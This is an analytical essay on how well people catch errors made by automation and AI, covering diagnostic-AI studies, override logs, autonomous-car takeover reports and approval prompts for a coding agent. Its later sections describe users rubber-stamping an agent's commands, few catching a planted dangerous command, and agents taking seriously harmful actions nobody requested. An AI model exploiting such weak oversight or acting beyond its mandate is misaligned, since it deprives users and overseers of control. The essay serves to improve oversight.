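The colours resemble the confidence display that helped pilots with the icing aid, and both can mislead when the model is confident but wrong. In the radiography study, the AI gave one of its wrong diagnoses with 99.3% confidence. A green light beside such a diagnosis would probably make the problem worse. The trial also won't show which part of the nudge caused any effect if physicians receive both parts together.

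Another approach is to have the AI explain its reasoning so that clinicians can find flaws in it. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose. Some worked alone. Others saw GPT-4's answer as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place.

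| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Wrong first diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | +5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% | +2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. The ranges in the last column depend on whether the accompanying explanation was right or wrong.

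Radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong first choice most often when they saw a ranked list, even though the list openly offered alternatives. Five plausible diagnoses may have made the model seem thorough, or left the radiologists feeling that someone had already considered the alternatives. But GPT-4 was wrong on only five, seven and four cases in the three formats, and not always the same ones, so its errors in the list format may have fallen on harder cases. Step-by-step reasoning also had an advantage because GPT-4 gave more correct diagnoses in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer brought a significant benefit, although this also removed cases in which the format could have mattered most.

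Visual explanations did less well. In the radiography study, the heatmap lowered accuracy on examinations with an abnormality from 65.9% to 57.6%. The AI's verdict, shown afterward, raised it to 72.4%. A heatmap shows which parts of the image influenced the AI's output, but the viewer still has to guess how the AI interpreted them.

### Right score, wrong plan

A false ECG report of ischaemia changed what residents did more than how they read the tracing. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split between judgement and action in breast imaging.

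Twenty radiology residents in Turkey read 15 invented case reports, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. For each case, they gave a BI-RADS score and chose a plan, such as a biopsy or a routine check in a year. Each case had two versions, one with an estimate that fit the case and one with an estimate that was wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case.

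| | Fitting estimate | Wrong estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct score | 109 of 150 (72.7%) | 93 of 150 (62.0%) |
| Correct plan | 126 of 150 (84.0%) | 101 of 150 (67.3%) |

Dusunceli Atman and colleagues report that residents changed the plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had scored correctly despite its wrong estimate. The reverse, a wrong score with a correct plan, supposedly occurred in only 4.3% of evaluations. The researchers conclude from this that residents judge independently when they classify a finding but defer to the AI when they decide what to do.

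The second figure can't be right. If 19.4% of the 93 correctly scored cases (18 of them) had a wrong plan, at most 75 had both a correct score and a correct plan. The residents chose 101 correct plans in all, so at least 26 of those plans (17% of the 150 evaluations) accompanied a wrong score. Residents therefore combined a correct plan with a wrong score more often than the reverse. Early-stage residents given a fitting estimate, for example, scored only 44% of the malignant cases correctly but chose the correct plan in 92%, so many of them underrated a cancer on the scale and still sent the patient for the right test.

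We also don't know whether the residents changed their answers in those 18 cases, because they gave none before seeing the estimate. Residents who saw a correct estimate also chose the wrong plan 16% of the time. The study is good evidence that wrong estimates harm plans, but weak evidence that they harm plans more than scores.

Advice can also change how sure a clinician feels without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), by Cîrlig and colleagues, ten residents read mammograms alone and then with AI. According to a summary by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, the AI changed the final category in 9.7% of readings and the resident's confidence in 19.2%. When only confidence changed, it was usually because the resident trusted the AI, without looking at the image again. A doctor who feels surer of a wrong diagnosis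 may skip the second opinion that would have caught the error, but comparing diagnoses before and after the advice would not detect the change in confidence.

### Why the results differ so much

| Study | How often the advice was wrong | Compared with | Result with wrong advice | Advice optional? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 cases | Right advice | 20% to 46% correct, down from about 80% | No |
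| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases | Right advice | Score 14 points lower over all six cases | Yes |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Half of cases | Right advice | 67% of plans correct, down from 84% | No |
| Rainey and colleagues | 9 of 21 cases | Own answers before advice | 4.8 points less accurate | No |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | The AI's own errors | Doctors who could not see the advice | Same error in 56% of consultations, up from 39% | No, but doctors could ignore it |

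The error rates in the first four rows, from 30% to 50%, are far higher than a hospital should tolerate, and they don't correlate with the size of the effect. The choice of baseline explains some of the variation in effect size, since comparing wrong advice with right advice counts the lost benefit of right advice as well as the harm from wrong advice. But on that same comparison, the drop from wrong estimates was only 17 points in the breast-imaging study, compared with 37 to 60 in Dratsch's.

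How easily people could check the advice probably matters more. The breast-imaging residents read a written description of the lesion, and a trained reader can hardly miss the conflict between a high risk estimate and a description of a harmless cyst. Dratsch's radiologists had to find the evidence in the image themselves. This difference would explain the otherwise odd result that fourth- and fifth-year residents still chose the correct plan in 89% of cases with a wrong estimate, while very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study got fewer than half of their ratings right.

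Within each study, more experienced people resisted wrong advice better. Early-stage breast-imaging residents' share of correct plans fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while the advanced residents' share hardly changed. Experience brings both skill at the task and scepticism about machines, and these studies can't separate the two. The early-stage residents' median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 among the advanced residents, which suggests that many early-stage residents didn't recognise the estimates as wrong.

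The source of the advice may matter less than its content. Sánchez cites a 2021 experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, labeled as coming from either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

Most physicians in the Pakistani trial chose to look at the advice, so making it optional did not protect them much. In a clinic, doctors would probably consult an optional AI mainly when they are unsure, which is also when they are least able to catch its errors. An experiment that shows every doctor advice on every case includes in its average many cases the doctor would have found easy.

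### When the advice helps overall

Clinicians can follow many wrong suggestions from an AI and still do better with it than without it. The doctors in the simulated consultations included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. They could not use any other reference source, so the gain over normal practice might be smaller. The company that makes the assistant is also one of the paper's listed affiliations.

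The strongest evidence of benefit comes from breast screening. Sánchez summarises a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and standard reading by two radiologists found 5.0. The trial also counted cancers that surfaced before the women's next screening. With those included, AI-supported reading had caught 80.5% of the cancers and standard reading 73.8%. The AI's prompts and its sorting of the cases more than made up for any harm done when it failed to flag a cancer. However, the totals can't be used to work out how many of the remaining misses were cancers that the AI had passed over and an alert reader would have seen.

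Clinicians may also fail to benefit from an AI that is better than they are. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on difficult written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked poor questions and so received worse answers than GPT-4 gave on its own. The trial did not measure how often either happened. If dismissal was common, a campaign to make doctors more sceptical of AI could cause more wrong diagnoses than it prevented.

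### In routine care

Among the language-model studies, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to real conditions. It was a randomised trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two Chinese medical centres. Some patients talked to a chatbot before their appointment, and the chatbot sent the specialist a report with a history, a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each report, and their consultations with these patients were 28.7% shorter than those with patients who had not used the chatbot.

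Tao and colleagues tested whether the specialists were copying the chatbot by training a classifier to tell the two groups' clinical notes apart. The classifier did little better than chance, and separate comparisons of history-taking, examinations, diagnoses, tests and treatment also showed no significant differences. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, which would have made the notes easier to tell apart.

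The study provides much less evidence about errors. The researchers did not plant any, and their purpose did not require it. If the chatbot's diagnosis were wrong in 5% of cases and specialists adopted half of those mistakes, only one note in 40 would contain a copied error, too few to make the two sets of notes look different. The chatbot's reports clearly disagreed with the specialists' notes in 2.8% to 5.7% of cases, depending on the part of the record. Some of those disagreements may be errors a specialist caught, but others may be good suggestions a specialist rejected.

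Some researchers have counted a deployed system's errors but not how often clinicians corrected them. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it. Sánchez reports that when independent researchers checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays, it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88% of its alerts were false. Each time the model missed a case, doctors and nurses had a chance to notice the sepsis without an alert. To learn how often they did, researchers would have to check the records for when staff first recognised the sepsis and whether they could have done so sooner.

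None of the nine main studies that Sánchez appraised measures how often clinicians correct a deployed AI. The Swedish ECG study is a rare example of research that does, but it looked at an older kind of software.

A hospital that wants to measure this also needs to record how well its doctors perform without AI before it introduces the AI. Sánchez describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In the three months before their clinics introduced AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of those they did without it. Different patients or the time of year might account for the drop. If the doctors had instead become less vigilant, a baseline from the later period would be too low,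 and the hospital would wrongly conclude that they would have missed the same growths before the AI was introduced.

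## Why few recorded interventions do not show that few were needed

Hospitals seldom know what share of an AI system's errors their clinicians correct, but software can easily log how often clinicians override it. If overrides are rare, a manager may conclude that the system is rarely wrong. The reasoning goes like this:

1. People could have intervened whenever the automation was wrong.
2. People who can correct an error nearly always do.
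3. People rarely intervened.
4. Therefore, the automation was rarely wrong.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that people correct nearly every error they can, and they often don't. In experiments with software that monitored gauges, people caught a third of the failures when the software's reliability stayed constant. In Swedish primary care, doctors corrected 41 of the 77 false computer diagnoses of abnormal heart rhythms for which they had recorded their own interpretation. The assumption does hold in some conditions, since people whose only task was to watch the gauges caught nearly every failure. Anyone who uses the argument therefore needs evidence of what share of errors people catch in their own workplace, and a count of interventions can't provide it.

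The assumption that people could have intervened is also wrong when automation fails too quickly for anyone to react, and those errors do not appear in a record of overrides either.

### Many explanations for the same count

If a person could have corrected every error, then

correct interventions = automation errors × catch rate.

An intervention record can supply only the number on the left. Suppose that an aid makes 10,000 recommendations and people override 90 of them. A later review finds that 60 of the overrides were right and that the other 30 rejected good advice. Many combinations of errors and catch rates would produce those 60 correct overrides, including these:

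| Errors by the aid | Catch rate | Correct overrides | Missed errors | True accuracy of the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 60 | 0 | 99.4% |
| 200 | 30% | 60 | 140 | 98% |
| 600 | 10% | 60 | 540 | 94% |

Someone who assumes the log includes every error will report that the aid is 99.4% accurate. If people caught only 30% of the errors, the aid was wrong 2% of the time, more than three times the 0.6% calculated from the log.

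A person's acceptance of a recommendation is also weaker evidence that it is correct than one might expect. With 200 errors and a 30% catch rate, acceptance lowers the chance of an error from 2% to 1.4%, because 140 of the 9,910 accepted recommendations are wrong. With 600 errors and a 10% catch rate, it lowers the chance only from 6% to 5.4%.

A falling count of interventions is just as ambiguous. Suppose the aid made 200 errors in its first 10,000 recommendations and people caught 30% of them, which gives 60 correct overrides. In the next 10,000, correct overrides fall to 30. If the aid now makes 100 errors and people still catch 30%, missed errors have halved, from 140 to 70. If it still makes 200 errors and people catch only 15%, missed errors have risen to 170. In the second case, a manager who relaxed supervision because overrides had fallen would make things worse. In practice, errors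 and the catch rate may well fall together, because people tend to monitor more reliable automation less closely.

### Overrides that were wrong

Few organisations review every override. Without the review in the example, a manager would see 90 overrides and might count each one as an error by the aid, giving an accuracy of 99.1%. That estimate would be too low if the aid made 60 errors and too high if it made 200. It would be right only if the aid happened to make 90 errors, of which people caught two-thirds.

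Gaube and colleagues warn that human oversight can introduce inaccuracies and biases. In the example, people overrode 60 wrong recommendations and 30 good ones, for a net gain of 30 if every override of a wrong recommendation led to the right result. That gain is the same whether the aid made 60 errors or 600. Reviewing the log can therefore show whether overrides do more good than harm, but not how many errors remain.

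### Which errors the log leaves out

Some kinds of error are much easier to miss than others, so the errors in a log are not even a fair sample of the kinds that occur.

Gaube and colleagues note that whether people catch an error depends partly on how detectable it is. People tend to miss errors that look plausible, and an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks in many steps) can make errors that pass the usual checks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes experienced developers who treat an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Developers who work this way will catch a program that crashes, but may accept one that passes every test and does the wrong thing.

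Suppose that half of the 200 errors in the example are obvious and half are plausible, and that people catch 55 of the obvious ones and 5 of the plausible ones. Of the 60 correct overrides in the log, 92% then concern obvious errors. If engineers use the log to choose what to repair, and their repairs eliminate every obvious error, correct overrides will fall from 60 to 5. Judged by the log, the aid will seem to make a twelfth as many errors as before, when it makes half as many. People will still miss 95 errors, down from 140.

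Heavy workload can also make people miss automation errors. People caught far fewer gauge failures when they had to steer and pump fuel as well, so a busy shift may produce fewer overrides even if the automation makes just as many errors. Even more needed interventions may go unrecorded if the conditions that raise workload also cause automation errors. Bad weather, for example, can both keep a pilot busy and make a sensor give false readings.

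Records of interventions may also omit the first failure. In the Berlin experiment with unreported faults, most participants who had only heard that the aid could fail missed the first such fault but caught the second. Other experiments gave mixed evidence that people miss first failures more often than later ones. Where this happens, a log of interventions would make a problem seem to have started later than it did.

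Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people do worse when an aid misses a problem or when it gives wrong advice. Film readers did worse on cancers that the software left unmarked than on those for which it marked the wrong place, while Skitka's students made more errors when their aid gave a wrong directive than when it gave none.

Silent errors, in which the automation fails to flag a problem, are harder to log whether or not someone catches them, because there is no recommendation to reject. If a doctor notices a dangerous drug interaction that the software failed to flag and prescribes something else, a log of rejected alerts does not record this successful intervention. The number of errors multiplied by the catch rate therefore overstates the number of interventions in such a log, which omits some errors that people caught as well as those they missed.

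### Test drivers who take over from automated cars

Public reports of drivers taking over from automated cars have the same gaps. Since 2014, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has required companies that test such cars to report *disengagements* every year. *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (California DMV, 2026) describes these as times when a safety driver took control because of a technology failure or other concern. The cars drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to 30 November 2025.

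The number of miles driven per takeover does not reliably measure safety. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains its new rules, notes that the old reporting requirement covered precautionary and routine interventions as well. An entry might mean that a driver took over to avoid hitting someone, or that a cautious driver preferred to steer past a school. The records also leave out cases where a driver should have taken over but didn't, because there was no disengagement to report.

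Suppose that two companies each drive 100,000 miles and that their cars make 100 errors that a driver should correct:

| | Company with cautious drivers | Company with less attentive drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Needed takeovers made | 90 | 50 |
| Needed takeovers missed | 10 | 50 |
| Needless takeovers | 110 | 0 |
| Miles per reported takeover | 500 | 2,000 |

The less attentive drivers miss five times as many errors, yet their company's cars appear four times as reliable. A company could improve its figure by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. The California DMV says the reports are not designed for comparing companies.

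The reports also leave out several categories of driving. Companies do not have to report disengagements by cars operating under deployment permits, or those that occur on private roads, in simulation or in other states. The reports also exclude systems below Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, which need constant human supervision. They therefore contain no data on how often ordinary owners fail to correct their cars' driver-assistance systems.

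### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or correctly predicted her path. The test driver had been looking at a phone for much of the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

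The driver needed to intervene but did so too late, taking hold of the steering wheel about two-hundredths of a second before the impact. Taking the wheel switched off the automated driving, so a log of every deactivation would include the crash. The second officer's last-minute switch to manual steering on the Royal Majesty would likewise count as an override. To recognise either as a miss, a reader would need to know when the person should have acted.

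A log of takeovers would not have recorded the Tempe driver's earlier glances at the phone. As long as the car drove correctly, an inattentive driver and an attentive one would produce the same empty log. Investigators learned of the glances from a camera facing the driver. The crash would not have appeared in California's disengagement reports in any case, because they exclude testing in other states.

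### What California now counts

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reported that some provisions took effect immediately and others would follow over the next few months.

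The new rules replace disengagement reports with a narrower measure. A company must report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the automated system from driving reliably. The California DMV dropped the old reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies and other commenters on the draft had also argued that reporting every routine deactivation was burdensome.

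The change should remove many needless takeovers from the record, but cases where a driver should have taken over and didn't will still be missing, because the measure only counts takeovers. It might also exclude some takeovers that were needed. If every component works as designed but the software misjudges where a pedestrian is going, somebody has to decide whether that is a malfunction. The companies, which have an interest in the answer, will presumably make that decision first.

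Other parts of the new system do not depend on a driver taking over, so they may capture errors that no driver corrected. In February, the California DMV said it planned to require reports of crashes, police notices for traffic violations, and hard braking on faster roads. Braking would count if it slowed the car by at least 3 metres per second (about 7 miles per hour) and stayed above a set rate of deceleration for at least half a second. But a car that passed too close to a cyclist without braking hard, crashing or drawing a police notice would still go unreported unless the driver stepped in.

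The rules at least provide a standard for judging missed takeovers. The California DMV defines a test driver as someone expected to monitor the road, supervise the automated system and be able to take over immediately. A company could use that definition to review video of its drivers, including video from drives when nobody took over.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Developers who use AI agents to write software leave a much larger record. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can run commands and change files on a user's computer. It normally asked the user to approve or reject these actions beforehand, until August 2026, when Anthropic began making an automated check the default.

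Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users approve 93% of requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%. Rejections had apparently fallen from 7% to 3%. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, or users may have stopped reading the requests. The two figures may also not be comparable, since neither post explains how Anthropic calculated its figure.

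The high approval rate alone does not establish that many users click through reflexively, though Anthropic takes it as a sign that they do, because careful users of a very good agent would also approve nearly everything. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that they do object to some things. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the difference between the two rates does not show how many dangerous commands they miss.

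Anthropic had better evidence from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. On the other hand, they knew somebody was evaluating them, and subtler dangers would be harder to spot. The decline over a session fits what Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late requests come from different people, and testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 requests.

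Anthropic published these results to support the switch to its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands, so it had a commercial reason to emphasise the weakness of manual approval. But unlike the 97% figure, the experiment's results directly measure a catch rate.

If the testers' catch rate applied to ordinary use, the number of rejections would be almost useless for tracking the number of dangerous commands. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are dangerous. At a rejection rate of 3%, users would reject about 3,000 requests, of which about 14 would be dangerous. If the number of dangerous commands doubled to 200, total rejections would rise by only about ten, too few to notice among thousands made for other reasons.

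Many actions never produce a permission request. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission requests. A harmful command in one of those sessions would count as neither an approval nor a rejection, so the most trusting users contribute the least to the approval rate.

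Anthropic also examined the agent's actions in sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. The figure is weak evidence about ordinary sessions because it comes only from flagged ones. Users also may not have approved every harmful action, since a standing rule could have allowed some automatically.

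### Interrupting an agent at work

Users can also interrupt an agent while it is working. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, a news report on another Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users.

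Anthropic attributes this to a change of strategy. New users check each action beforehand and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users catch a larger share of errors. They may give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes, and they may now interrupt to stop errors they once stopped by rejecting a request. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

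Users often interrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to an error. The most common reason, at 32%, was to provide corrections or missing technical context, which includes both the agent's mistakes and things the user had forgotten to mention. In 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had already received enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

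People also correct an agent without interrupting it. On complex tasks, Claude Code stops to ask a question more often than people interrupt it, and a user can correct a mistaken plan when answering. A developer may also find a bug after the agent has finished and fix it by hand. Counting these fixes would require comparing the agent's work with the version the developer eventually kept.

Surveys of developers have the same problem that the FAA team faced with pilots' reports, since people can describe only the errors they noticed. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, respondents stepped in mainly when an agent departed from the intent, scope or direction of the task. They tended to want pauses where they had seen agents go wrong. For example, those who had intervened because an agent misunderstood the task were more likely to want a pause when instructions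 were ambiguous. Designers who add pauses only where users ask for them may therefore leave out the situations in which users have been missing errors.

Even a deliberate choice to accept an agent's suggestion may not be an independent judgement. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. Some decisions had more than one reasonable answer, and the researchers randomly varied which one the agent favoured. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. The favoured option was not an error, so accepting it was not a missed intervention. But a log would record about the same level of agreement whichever option the agent had favoured, so the agreement is weak evidence that the analysts would have chosen that option on their own.

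## Estimating how many interventions are missing

A log of overrides records the errors people caught. To estimate how many they missed, an organisation needs evidence that does not depend on anyone having intervened. It can plant errors, re-examine accepted cases, bring in a second reviewer, follow up outcomes or watch people at work.

The aid in the earlier example made 10,000 recommendations. Operators overrode 90 of them, 60 correctly. Suppose the aid made 200 errors, all of which the operators could have corrected, but their manager doesn't know this. A good method should give the manager an estimate close to 200 needed interventions, 140 of them missed.

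### Planting errors

The manager slips 50 wrong recommendations into the operators' ordinary work, and the operators catch 15 of them, or 30%. If they catch real errors at the same rate, the 60 correct overrides imply

60 ÷ 0.30 = 200 needed interventions.

With only 50 planted errors, the 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 19% to 44%, which puts the number of needed interventions between about 137 and 314. The count of 60 interventions is also partly due to chance, since the same operators might have caught 50 or 70 of the same 200 errors. Allowing for that widens the range to roughly 130 to 330. If the manager planted 200 errors and the operators caught 60 of them, the first range would narrow to about 164 to 249, but the operators would face twice as many errors as usual.

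The estimate assumes that planted errors are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose that, as before, operators catch 55% of the aid's 100 obvious errors and 5% of its 100 plausible ones. If 40 of the 50 planted errors are obvious, operators will catch about 45% of them, and the manager will estimate 133 needed interventions instead of 200. Estimating each kind separately would remove this bias, but it needs far more planted errors. If operators caught one of 25 plausible planted errors and the log contained five real plausible errors, the total number of real plausible errors could be anywhere from about 26 to 700.

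Planted errors must also be harmless, so someone has to withdraw each one before anybody acts on it. Testing for omission errors requires a problem that the aid doesn't flag, and inventing a case is safer than withholding a real warning.

### Artificial threats in airport baggage

Many airports already plant artificial threats in X-ray images of passengers' bags. Software for this, called threat image projection, adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb, usually to 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the software reveals whether the threat was artificial. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it.

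*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at a European airport took between 2015 and 2019. The software added an image of a threat to the X-rays of 2.9% of cabin bags. The X-ray machines had no automatic explosive detection, so the tests measured how well screeners searched unaided rather than how well they corrected a machine, but the method would be the same for both.

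The airport also ran covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the artificial threats also did better on the covert tests, so the artificial threat scores are relevant to detecting real threats. But the artificial threats were easier, with the average score rising to around 90% over the four years, while screeners found the item in only 79% of the covert tests. Taking 90% as the catch rate would therefore underestimate the share of real threats that screeners miss, which the covert tests suggest is about one in five.

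One reason may be that many of the images look fake. The software puts each threat in a random place, where it can look wrong, and in earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners considered about a third of such images unrealistic. Another reason may be that screeners recognize images they have seen before. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year, which could still leave many repeats. The rising scores might reflect better screening or better memory for the images, and the data can't separate the two.

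Miss rates in covert tests also depend on what the testers choose to hide and how well they hide it. Screeners at this airport did much worse on the tests that its quality team had rated as complex. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) cites a miss rate of 95% for baggage screeners, compared with 21% at this airport. Differences in test difficulty probably explain much of the gap.

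Judging one person takes many tests. In the airport data, each screener had to be shown an average of about 125 artificial threats in a half-year before their score was reliable enough for a rough comparison with colleagues, and about 214 before it was reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining. These numbers rose as scores clustered near the maximum. In the last half-year, 82% of screeners had seen too few images to meet the stricter standard. The manager's 50 planted errors are therefore enough for a rough estimate of the whole team's catch rate, but too few to identify its careless members.

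### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Planting errors too often can inflate the catch rate, even if each one is realistic. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect or the *rare-target effect*. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes the first experiment to examine this, in which people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. The effect occurs without any automation, so some of the decline in monitoring that accompanies more reliable automation may occur simply because there is rarely anything to find.

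*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more willing to decide that nothing was there, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The shift was larger when targets became rarer, and when people learned after every decision whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was no target. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the pooled estimate may be too large. Few of the studies tested a prevalence below 1%, although many real errors are that rare.

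The best test in ordinary work comes from breast screening. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an American hospital over nine months. They gave the cases invented names and records and kept the results from becoming official. This raised the share of cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a fake case.

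In the clinic, the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers, or 30%. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer, and missed an average of 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were visible.

The two settings differed in more than the frequency of cancer. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study, and no patient's treatment depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful. But people also try harder when they know someone is scoring them. The 30% is not the hospital's general miss rate, because some of the 50 mammograms came from women whose cancer a radiologist had already missed once, which probably made the set harder than usual.

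Suppose a clinic detects 70 cancers and misses 30. Dividing the 70 detected cancers by the correct catch rate of 70% gives the true total of 100, but dividing by the laboratory's rate of 88% gives about 80, which leaves out about 20 of the 30 missed cancers.

Planting errors can also change how well people catch the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked students to search for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of the ordinary trials. For some students, the researchers mixed 50 extra trials, all with a T, into 250 ordinary ones, which raised the overall share to 25%. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without more false alarms. In a further experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind that appeared more often in the extra trials.

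Frequent planting can make operators catch more errors, which improves safety, at least for errors that resemble the planted ones, but complicates measurement. Suppose the catch rate rises to 60% for planted and real errors alike. Operators would then make 120 correct overrides in the next 10,000 recommendations, and 120 ÷ 0.60 still gives 200 real errors. The estimate is wrong if the manager applies the 60% rate to the earlier log, where 60 ÷ 0.60 gives only 100, or stops planting errors and assumes the rate will stay at 60%. It is also wrong if operators get better at catching only the planted kind.

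The manager should therefore plant errors rarely, vary them, and apply the resulting catch rate only to the period when they were planted. Fifty planted errors among 10,000 recommendations would raise the error rate from 2% to about 2.5%, which is probably too little to change anyone's habits.

### Re-examining accepted cases

Alternatively, the manager could draw 500 of the 9,910 accepted recommendations at random and have an expert check them. If seven are wrong, the estimate is

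7 ÷ 500 × 9,910 ≈ 139 missed errors.

Adding the 60 that people caught gives about 199 needed interventions and a catch rate of 30%. This method doesn't require convincing fake errors or an assumption about which errors operators find hard, but it does require an expert who can recognise an error. If the aid can also err by failing to flag a problem, the sample should include cases it did not flag.

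Gaube and colleagues give an example of oversight for brain scans in which a senior radiologist audits decisions and software records diagnoses for the audit. An audit of only positive findings, like the Swedish ECG audit, would leave out everything the computer missed.

This estimate is imprecise because it rests on only seven errors. The 95% interval for the share of accepted cases that are wrong runs from about 0.7% to 2.9%, which means between 67 and 284 missed errors and a catch rate between 17% and 47%. Here, 500 expert checks give an estimate no more precise than 50 planted errors do.

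The rarer the errors, the larger the sample has to be. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a fraction *r* of its value, with 95% confidence, the manager needs about

*n* = 3.84 × (1 − *p*) ÷ (*r*² × *p*)

cases:

| Share of accepted cases that are wrong | Checks needed to estimate it to within a half | Checks needed to estimate it to within a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4% | 1,100 | 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 15,000 | 96,000 |
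| 0.01% | 150,000 | 960,000 |

These figures are for samples from a very large number of cases. With only 9,910 cases, about 4,000 checks would be enough for the second figure in the top row.

A sample with no errors can also be misleading. If 0.1% of accepted cases are wrong, there is about a 61% chance that 500 checks will find none of them. The manager would need about 3,000 checks without an error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

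The expert's own mistakes matter more when errors are rare. If the expert finds all seven wrong cases but also marks 1% of the correct ones as wrong, that adds about five false errors and raises the estimate of missed errors from 139 to about 238. A second check of the dozen cases marked as wrong would remove most of these false errors with little extra work.

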